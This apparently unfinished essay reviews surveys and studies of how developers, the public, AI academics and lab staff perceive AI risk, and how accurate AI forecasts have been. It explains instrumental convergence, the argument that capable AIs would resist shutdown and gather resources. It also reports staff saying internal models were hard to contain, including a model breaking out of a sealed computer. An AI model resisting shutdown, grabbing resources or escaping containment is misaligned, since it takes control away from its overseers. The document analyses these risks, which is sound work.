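Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users were positive about AI, a higher share than among other developers. So heavier users like AI more in a given year, although developers as a whole came to like it less during a year in which use spread quickly. Self-selection could explain both findings if enthusiasts started early and use the tools most, while reluctant developers started later because their employers or colleagues expected it. These newcomers would raise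 the share of developers who use AI but not the share who approve of it. Some developers may also have changed their minds after finding faults in the tools. Only a survey that follows the same people from year to year could show how much each explanation contributed.

Stack Overflow says that trust rose enormously between the two latest surveys, from 31% to 87%, but the figures are not comparable. In 2026 developers chose among these answers:

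| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The 87% includes everyone except those who answered "I do not trust it for most work tasks" and a small "not sure" group. Only 7% trusted AI with important decisions. Someone who trusts a tool only after checking its work could just as well have said a year earlier that they distrusted its accuracy.

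Developers mostly use AI to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake can affect customers at once. This is a broadly sensible way to use an unreliable assistant, because feedback on coding and finding bugs is quick, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience. But a security hole in code that runs well may go unnoticed for months, so a developer could check carefully and still trust the output too much.

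Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part in these surveys and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The number of responses also fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 31,000 in 2026, so part of any change could come from who answered. Developers who trust AI's code may also still be concerned about AI, and those who find the code excellent may worry more about losing their jobs for that reason.

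### Knowing the arguments about risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the third kind of familiarity. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Field counted people as experts if they had worked in machine learning for at least a year after their degree or had published a peer-reviewed paper. Most participants had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth did AI safety research. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

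Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Scalable oversight is a set of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

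Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals. Suppose one highly capable system has the goal of running a factory and another has the goal of curing a disease. Neither can succeed if someone switches it off, and both could do more with more money and computers. Each would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even if nobody had designed it to value its own survival. Much of the worry about losing control of AI rests on this argument.

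| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but this understates how widely it is known, because another 16% in the table knew a little about it.

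People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents knew little or nothing of instrumental convergence by name, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Specialists can be unfamiliar with terms close to their own work. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means training a model to minimise its average error on its data.

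Participants then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Fifteen percent of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Similarly, 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

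The link between unfamiliarity and low concern is modest, though Field calls it strong in the conclusion. A correlation of −0.23 explains about 5% of the variance. In a large group with that correlation, about 57% of the people who knew the term better than average would be less inclined than average to call the risk overstated. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40. Only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, so the gap between 29% and 41% amounts to roughly three of them giving a different answer.

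The link between familiarity and concern could run in either direction. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, in which case experts would worry more if they learned the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are also the most likely to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary.

The safety researchers in the sample show how much the second reading could explain. They disagreed strongly that the risk was overstated (an average of 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff), and they know the terms because it is their job. Their published averages fit a group of just seven people, about 8% of those who gave their occupation. Suppose that they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. Their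 answers on overstated risk were about 1.7 points lower than other people's, and those answers had a standard deviation of 1.19. The correlation that these seven people would create on their own is

0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.16.

So about two-thirds of the correlation could come from seven people, even if knowing the term had no connection with anyone else's opinion. The two assumed figures are guesses, because Field published the group differences in familiarity only as a chart, but they fit the percentages in the table. People often choose safety research because they are already concerned, which would make this self-selection.

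Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One text, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was about the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but no text clearly changed their opinions.

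If knowing the arguments greatly raised concern, reading them should have had some effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only large differences between the texts. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for months of study. The result is slight evidence that concern comes before knowledge of the arguments, and it gives no reason to think that teaching engineers a few terms would alarm them.

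People who knew the arguments about AI risk also tended to hold different opinions from people who knew the technology. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about empirical machine learning. Field relates this to a divide between people who start from the systems they work with and people who reason about what much more advanced systems might do. The first group may be less worried because they understand the technology, or because they are judging future systems by current ones. Field collected these answers before the AI systems of 2026 existed. At the time, 42% of participants agreed that AI better than the best human scientists at research was too far away to worry about, and some of them have probably changed their minds since.

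### Staff at the leading AI companies

The people with the most direct experience of the strongest AI systems work for the companies that build them. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

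OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anonymous accounts can establish that some people with access are worried and what they say worries them. They are more convincing when several people describe the same events independently. But they cannot show how common the worry is. Forty worried employees would seem like many to a reporter, but they would be 1% of a company of 4,000. Alarmed people also have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. And readers cannot tell whether an unnamed source ran the containment tests or only heard about them.

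The sources' motives give reasons both to trust and to doubt their alarm. Employees whose pay and shares depend on a company's success have a reason to play down its dangers, so their alarm deserves more weight than a competitor's would. But claiming that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its power, and employees can use a leak to influence an internal argument about strategy. Self-selection could also produce concern, because some people join AI companies because they worry about AI. It can't easily explain why staff would "no longer" believe that the models were safe to release, since that implies they changed their minds after joining. However, "no longer" is the reporter's wording, and no published survey tracks staff opinion before and after the supposed change.

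If the account is accurate, it is evidence that close contact with AI does not always reduce concern. The staff had seen tests go wrong, which few members of the public have. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes gets a long run of harmless answers, while someone who tests whether a model will break out of a sealed computer may watch it succeed. Both are familiar with AI, but their experiences support opposite conclusions about its risk. The public and the staff are also judging different systems, so the public's relative calm about chatbots and the staff's worry about unreleased models could both be reasonable.

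The companies could settle the question of numbers cheaply by having an outside body ask every employee the same questions twice a year, keep their names confidential, and publish the results by type of job.

### Learning, complacency or self-selection

Self-selection could account for almost all the findings on use, because people who feared AI had a reason to avoid it. Daily users of AI like it more, people who consult chatbots about their health see a little less risk in automated medicine, and people who use AI at home support more of its applications. The same problem arises with Carbone and colleagues' Italian IT staff, who felt safer than their peers and reported taking more precautions.

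The developers' behavior fits calibration best, because they mostly use AI for work they can check. But nobody compared how often they trusted its output with how often the output was right. The evidence for complacency is weaker, since none of these studies measured whether anyone's concern had fallen or whether a fall was justified.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would recruit people who rarely use AI and randomly assign half of them to use an assistant regularly for several months. Before and after, both groups would rate their concern about specific harms, such as wrong medical advice, job losses and loss of human control. They would also estimate something the researchers could check, such as how many of 100 everyday questions the assistant gets wrong.

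Suppose that it gets ten wrong, and that people who don't use it guess 30.

| Result for people assigned to use AI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They worry less about errors and guess about 12 | They have learned how reliable it is |
| They worry less and guess 2 | They have become complacent |
| They worry and guess the same as the others, although people who chose AI for themselves are calmer | The calm came from self-selection |

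The researchers would have to analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who gave up after a week. If they counted only the people who carried on, participants would again be choosing their own groups. Two more groups could take courses, one on how AI works and the other on the arguments about its risks, so that one study would test all three kinds of familiarity. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would require about 400 people per group, or 1,600 in all, including a group that receives nothing.

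Even this experiment could measure the accuracy of people's concern only for harms that happen often enough to be counted. Participants' concern about losing control of AI might rise or fall over the months, but no test at the end could show whether the change had made it more accurate. For dangers of that kind, the closest thing to a check is how accurate people's past forecasts about AI have been.

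## How experts and the public differ

Psychologists have compared experts' and laypeople's judgments of risk since the 1970s. The evidence that experts see the real danger while the public goes by its feelings was thin even for nuclear power and pesticides, though many readers took the early results to show this. The claim is harder to support for AI, because the people who study it disagree enormously about its dangers.

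### The ranking of 30 hazards

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of the 30 activities and technologies from the 1978 questionnaire. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of the Active Club (a service organisation for business people) and 15 experts whose work involved assessing risks. *Rating the Risks* reported the results in 1979, and Slovic reprinted the ranking in his 1987 article in *Science*. The table gives the ranks of 11 of the 30 items, where 1 is the riskiest.

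| Activity or technology | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
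| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts ranked nuclear power 20th for risk and X-rays seventh, while League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd. But the lay groups also disagreed with one another. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth and considered pesticides much safer than the students did.

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each item kills. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items, and these correlated at 0.92 with the experts' average risk ratings, compared with 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for students. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated risk as synonymous with annual deaths.

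Laypeople's ratings followed the death toll less closely than experts' did, partly because laypeople did not know it. *Lesson 2 Background Notes* gives a technical estimate of 150,000 American deaths a year from smoking, while League members guessed 6,900 and students 2,400. But ignorance of the death toll does not explain why nuclear power ranked first, since both groups thought it killed very few people in an ordinary year. Their ratings also reflected dread, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and how many people might die in a disastrous year. Together with their own estimates of annual deaths, these factors closely predicted both groups' ratings, with a correlation of 0.95.

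All four groups gave the 30 items similar scores on the nine qualities, such as dread and control. The experts therefore described nuclear power much as the public did, but their risk ratings were unrelated to these scores. Experts and the public disagreed more about what should count as "risk" than about what nuclear power is like.

The instructions may have encouraged this difference, because they asked about the risk of dying, which someone who works with risk estimates would naturally take to mean a death rate. Because the result reflects how 15 people understood a question, it doesn't show that experts in general care only about the number of deaths.

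### Doubts about the experts' advantage

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the laypeople in age, sex, education and other characteristics related to risk ratings. A gap between the two groups may therefore have little to do with what the experts know.

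Only one earlier study had checked whether experts' ratings were closer to the true death rates, and it used the same 15 experts. They included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a government regulator of hazardous materials, so none of them could have been a specialist in most of the 30 items. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, ran a fairer test with underwriters, who judge how likely people are to die in order to set the terms of their insurance. The underwriters estimated the frequency of various causes of death more accurately than university students did, but only slightly. Both groups were quite good at putting the causes in order, but they overestimated the chance of dying from each one and underestimated how much deadlier some are than others. If one cause kills 100 times as many people as another, someone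 making the second mistake might say 20 times.

Sjöberg also doubted that experts think about risk differently from other people. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a page from a European project on culture and disasters, describes his 1994 study with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg. Specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every risk from nuclear technology as low, but they rated radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as high as the public did. These ratings could mean that experts are calm only about the technology they manage. They could also be correct, since the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year. CARISMAND also reports that experts' ratings have the same structure as the public's, which contradicts the 1979 finding that dread and the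 other qualities were unrelated to experts' judgments.

In *Risk Perception*, a review of research on nuclear waste, Sjöberg (1998) argued that perceived risk depends more on attitudes and moral values, and less on reasoning about facts, than researchers had believed. If so, experts' perceptions of risk may also depend on their attitudes and values, which training need not remove.

The best evidence of how experts and the public differ comes from toxicology. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public about basic ideas in the field. The two groups differed greatly, and the researchers thought the public held some misconceptions that experts should correct. But the toxicologists also differed among themselves, with those in industry seeing chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were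 also sharply divided about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, and much chemical regulation rests on the assumption that they can.

Because toxicologists' views differ by employer, "the expert view" of a chemical depends on who is on the panel. A committee drawn from chemical companies would differ more from the public than one drawn from universities. The difference between employers does not prove that industry toxicologists are biased. Companies may attract people who already think chemicals are safe, and their staff may have seen reassuring test results that outsiders have not.

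### German academics and the German public on AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares the answers of the 1,100 Germans surveyed about 71 possible futures with those of 119 academics who work on AI. The academics also rated 15 randomly chosen statements on the same scales, from −100 to 100.

| Average rating | Public | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
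| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The academics saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and expected more of the statements to come true. Even so, their overall verdict was slightly negative. Brauner and colleagues note that the effects were small. Their test statistics imply a gap in perceived risk of about half a standard deviation of people's average ratings. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen member of the public would see more risk than a randomly chosen academic about 64% of the time.

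The two groups also put the 71 futures in a similar order. Their ratings of overall value correlated at 0.86 and their expectations at 0.73. The results show nothing like the gap over nuclear power, which League members ranked as the riskiest item and experts ranked 20th. The groups did disagree on some individual statements.

| In ten years, AI … | Expected, public | Expected, academics | Risk, public | Risk, academics |
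|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | −6 | 49 | 16 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| divides society | 42 | 44 | 47 | 58 |
| knows everything about me | 44 | 35 | 61 | 74 |

About 25 academics rated each statement, so their averages have a margin of error of roughly 25 points. The gaps on the risk of self-driving cars and on the chance of losing control of AI are too large to be due to chance. The academics' higher risk ratings for social division and loss of privacy could be due to chance, but they still cast doubt on the abstract's claim that experts "consistently" perceive lower risks.

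The published averages show that the academics were more negative than the public about AI destroying humanity (−81 versus −43) and dividing society (−78 versus −40), but the article's text mistakenly describes the public as more negative.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much people's overall rating of AI changed with their rating of risk or benefit when the other stayed the same. For the public, the weight on risk was −0.361, so a person who rated risk ten points higher than someone with the same benefit rating would rate AI's value about 3.6 points lower. For the academics, the weight was −0.195, so the same difference in risk would mean a rating about two points lower. The weights on benefit were similar, at 0.703 for the public and 0.623 for the academics.

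The researchers checked this difference by adding a variable for group membership, which tests whether one group's ratings are higher overall. It doesn't test whether the groups weigh risk differently, but the published standard errors allow a rough test of that. The gap between the two groups' risk weights is about 2.5 times its standard error, which would be unusual if the groups weighed risk alike.

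The difference in weights does little to explain why the public is more negative, however. Someone can take the academics' regression formula, which has a baseline of −10.1, and put in the public's average ratings:

−10.1 − (0.195 × 34.7) + (0.623 × −5.2) = −20.1.

The public rated AI's value at −19.7, and its rating would be just as negative under the academics' formula. That formula gives risk less weight but also starts from a lower baseline, and the two differences cancel out. The public is more negative than the academics because it sees more risk and, above all, less benefit in the same futures.

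There are good reasons not to attribute the gap to expertise. Brauner and colleagues recruited the academics through their own contacts and by emailing about 450 researchers, who could pass the survey on. Of the 119 academics, 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI, 51 called themselves well informed, and 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities. Their median experience was five years.

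The academics were also younger than the public sample (median age 36.5 against 51), and more of them were men (78% against 48%). Older Germans in the public survey saw more risk. If the correlation between age and perceived risk were 0.15, the age difference alone would account for about five of the 15 points between the groups.

The academics took no longer than the public did, with a median of 9.5 minutes for the whole survey, so their ratings were quick reactions too. The survey had no scales for dread or novelty, the qualities on which the classic studies found that experts and the public differed most. It therefore cannot show whether the public rates AI as riskier because the public dreads it more.

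The overall pattern matches an earlier result described by Brauner and colleagues. In a 2007 study, Michael Siegrist and colleagues compared how 375 laypeople and 46 experts viewed nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. The experts saw less risk, and benefit affected people's judgments of the technology more than risk did. Siegrist and colleagues concluded that the gap reflected differences in values as well as knowledge. But experts do not always see less danger than the public, since health specialists tend to rate smoking and obesity as more serious than the public does.

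### The gap depends on who counts as an expert

The best-known comparison of expert and public views on AI is a survey that Pew Research Center conducted in 2024 and published in 2025. Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people living in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

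That gap is much wider than the German one, but Pew's experts also disagreed considerably among themselves. A positive effect was expected by 63% of the men and 36% of the women. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. Had half been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, so the imbalance accounts for perhaps six points of the 39-point gap between the experts and the public. Views also differed by employer, as they did among the toxicologists. About 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

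The experts in Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) were much gloomier. The 2025 survey covered 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public.

| Answer | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is negative now | 83% | 46% |
| AI's effect on society will be negative in future | 77% | 51% |
| AI brings no net benefit in any listed area, such as healthcare or research | 56% | 21% |
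| Companies may train AI on public data without consent | 4% | 31% |

The public was again more negative than the experts, but half the practitioners expected AI to do society more harm than good, while most of Pew's experts expected it to do their country good. Both groups work on AI, yet the two surveys give very different impressions of what "AI experts" think.

Recruitment probably explains much of this. Loakman and Lin used university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people swap survey answers. Anyone who saw the link could take part, and people with strong feelings about AI were more likely to respond. They kept academics and industry staff who rated both their general and their technical knowledge of AI at 3 or more out of 5. Pew recruits its panel at random and Loakman and Lin did not, so their figures are less reliable than Pew's, although they argue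 that Pew's use of a standing panel creates a "substantial response bias". With 76 practitioners, the figure of 51% also has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The largest expert surveys cover researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with a response rate of about 15%. Most (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The same person can hold both views, but a question that makes people choose between excitement and concern would hide this.

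The researchers' answers were also as sensitive to wording as the public's. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116, even though the second should follow soon after the first. These forecasts date from 2023, and AI has since advanced faster than most people expected, so the researchers would probably give earlier dates now.

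Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned another kind of expert, 272 specialists in AI's risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or safety research, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Each participant judged only the risks they knew about, out of 24 in the study.

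For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and the ability to design weapons. The estimate for false information was 12.8%.

These percentages are easy to misread because "catastrophe" covered harms of unequal size: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more, so preventing a million deaths would be worth about $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. An expert might expect false information to cost $100 billion within five years without expecting it to kill anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match,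 and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

Experts were asked which three of 24 risks concerned them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. If they had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Even specialists in AI risk do not agree on which danger is worst.

Whether experts are more or less alarmed than the public can therefore depend on which experts are surveyed. Conference authors are less alarmed than the public, but risk specialists might well be more alarmed. Nobody has asked risk specialists and a representative sample of the public the same questions. In Field's small survey, safety researchers rejected the claim that the dangers were overstated far more strongly than industry staff did.

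### What experts disagree about

Evidence can settle disagreements about facts but not about values, so the two call for different treatment. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tried to distinguish them by analysing guests' statements about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, which consists of long interviews, mostly with scientists and technology executives. The study used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments first diverged.

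Of the basic disagreements over whether AI threatens human existence, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot keep control of superintelligent AI, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

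Nearly half of the disagreements about jobs concerned forecasts, such as whether new kinds of work will replace the old ones as they did after earlier inventions. Values mattered more in disagreements about AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that chatbots can make people less lonely, but he thought contact with a real person was better.

The podcast is a narrow sample, and some guests are experts in other subjects. People also leave their values unstated when they assume everyone shares them. The models inferred 42.5% of the value judgments from context and may have missed others. Koçak and colleagues reply that a separate project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also traced the disagreement to differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. If Koçak and colleagues are right, experts disagree about AI's most serious risks mainly because they expect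 different things to happen.

### AI has no death rate to track

The classic comparison of experts and the public worked because researchers could compare both groups' ratings with an estimate of deaths that most people accepted. That estimate came from recorded deaths for motor vehicles and from models for nuclear power, where the highest estimate was still only about 38 times the lowest.

Investigators can count a few of the harms from AI, such as crashes by self-driving cars, which they can compare with crashes by human drivers. For these harms, researchers could repeat the 1979 study and find out whether experts' or the public's estimates were closer to the counts.

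Saeri and colleagues found the most disagreement about risks such as loss of control, and attributed it to the lack of historical rates from which to start. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within a century, and another thinks the chance is one in 10,000. With eight billion people and the risk spread evenly over 100 years, the first estimate implies an average of 4 million deaths a year, 500 times the 8,000 implied by the second. There is no record that could show which estimate is closer.

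When experts rate AI as less risky than the public does, this does not show that the public overestimates the risk. An expert who ranked nuclear power 20th in risk in 1979 could cite a death toll, but an academic who gives AI a low risk score can only cite a forecast, and other experts make quite different forecasts.

### Whether dread is an error or a value

Even people who agree on the size of a risk could still disagree about whether the public's dread should influence policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong feelings make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. One of his examples was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants would pay about $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, roughly in line with the odds. Probability made much less difference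 when the outcome was more vivid. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 if the chance was 1% and $10 if it was 99%.

The best argument for treating dread as an error is that acting on it can kill people. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. A country that closes reactors because people dread them and burns coal instead will have more deaths from air pollution. Those who die did not choose the policy, and their deaths matter as much as deaths from a meltdown. Sunstein concluded that governments should respond to people's considered values but not to fears based on mistakes about the odds, though he accepted that fear itself does harm that officials may try to reduce.

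Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk is "much richer than that of the experts" and includes legitimate concerns that technical estimates leave out. A hazard may deserve extra caution because the people exposed did not agree to it, because others profit from it, or because it could harm future generations. Disasters also do harm beyond the deaths they cause. Ten thousand deaths in one city in a day would destroy families, hospitals and local government in a way that the same number spread across a continent over a year would not, so it is not an arithmetical mistake to think the first is worse.

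Dread can also be a reasonable response to the possibility that the experts are wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a one in a million chance of a catastrophe each year, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something and the true chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. This reasoning applies most strongly to new and poorly understood technologies.

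Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of a judgment, which average ratings of risk combine. One part is how likely a harm is. This has a right answer, even if nobody knows it, and people who let dread change their estimate are making an error. The other part is how much the harm should matter, given its likelihood. This is a question of values, and experts have no special authority over it.

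Sunstein has the stronger case on self-driving cars. If they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and dread keeps them off the road, people will die unnecessarily. Slovic's point about consent still matters, because pedestrians did not agree to share the street with the cars.

Slovic's case is stronger for loss of control of AI. Probability neglect requires a known probability for people to neglect, and experts' estimates of this one differ by a factor of hundreds. Extinction would also be irreversible, fall on people who had no say, and leave no later generations, all features that Slovic thought a death count leaves out.

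The German public and the academics disagreed partly about how likely some outcomes are. The public thought AI was more likely than not to escape human control within ten years (18 on the scale), while the academics thought it unlikely (−24). Which group proves closer to the truth does not depend on anyone's values.

Researchers could test for probability neglect. They could tell one random group that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century is 1 in 100 and another that it is 1 in 10,000, then ask both how much they would pay or give up to prevent it. If the two groups gave the same answer, Sunstein's explanation would fit. If the first group would give up far more, people would be taking the odds into account, and their remaining disagreement with experts would have to come from different estimates or different values.

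## Whose forecasts about AI have proved right

If the public and academics disagree about whether AI will escape human control, events will eventually show which group was closer, but most of the forecast dates are years away. People can already check some predictions about AI that researchers, forecasters, company leaders and members of the public have made since 2022. Nearly all of these concern what AI can do, such as how well it does on a maths test, so they show who underestimated AI, not who is right to fear it.

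### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the event happens, a 5% forecast scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If it doesn't, they score 0.0025 and 0.25.

Forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 50% to be safe would give 0.25, and rounding down to zero would give 0.30.

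A single bad score proves little. Someone who correctly gives 5% to each of 20 events should expect one of them to happen, and if one does, their average score will be 0.0475 despite a score of 0.90 on that event. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. An OpenAI system solved one in September. This may have been the one time in 20, but Alexander also notes that the forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which does count against them.

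Scores are also comparable only when people answer the same questions. Someone who forecasts only very unlikely events can say 2% every time and get an excellent score without any skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* explains that, in its ranking of human and AI forecasters, plain Brier scores no longer gave a fair comparison once forecasters answered different questions.

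### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

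The experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out.

By September 2025 the institute had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions and described those outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

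| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but only slightly on the Olympiad. On that forecast, scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts got 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where a lower score is better.

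The experts' advantage on AI may come partly from a general expectation that technology moves fast. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups were also too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were again further off. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, with accuracy that would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But even the experts and superforecasters, taken individually, did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

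### The expert panel

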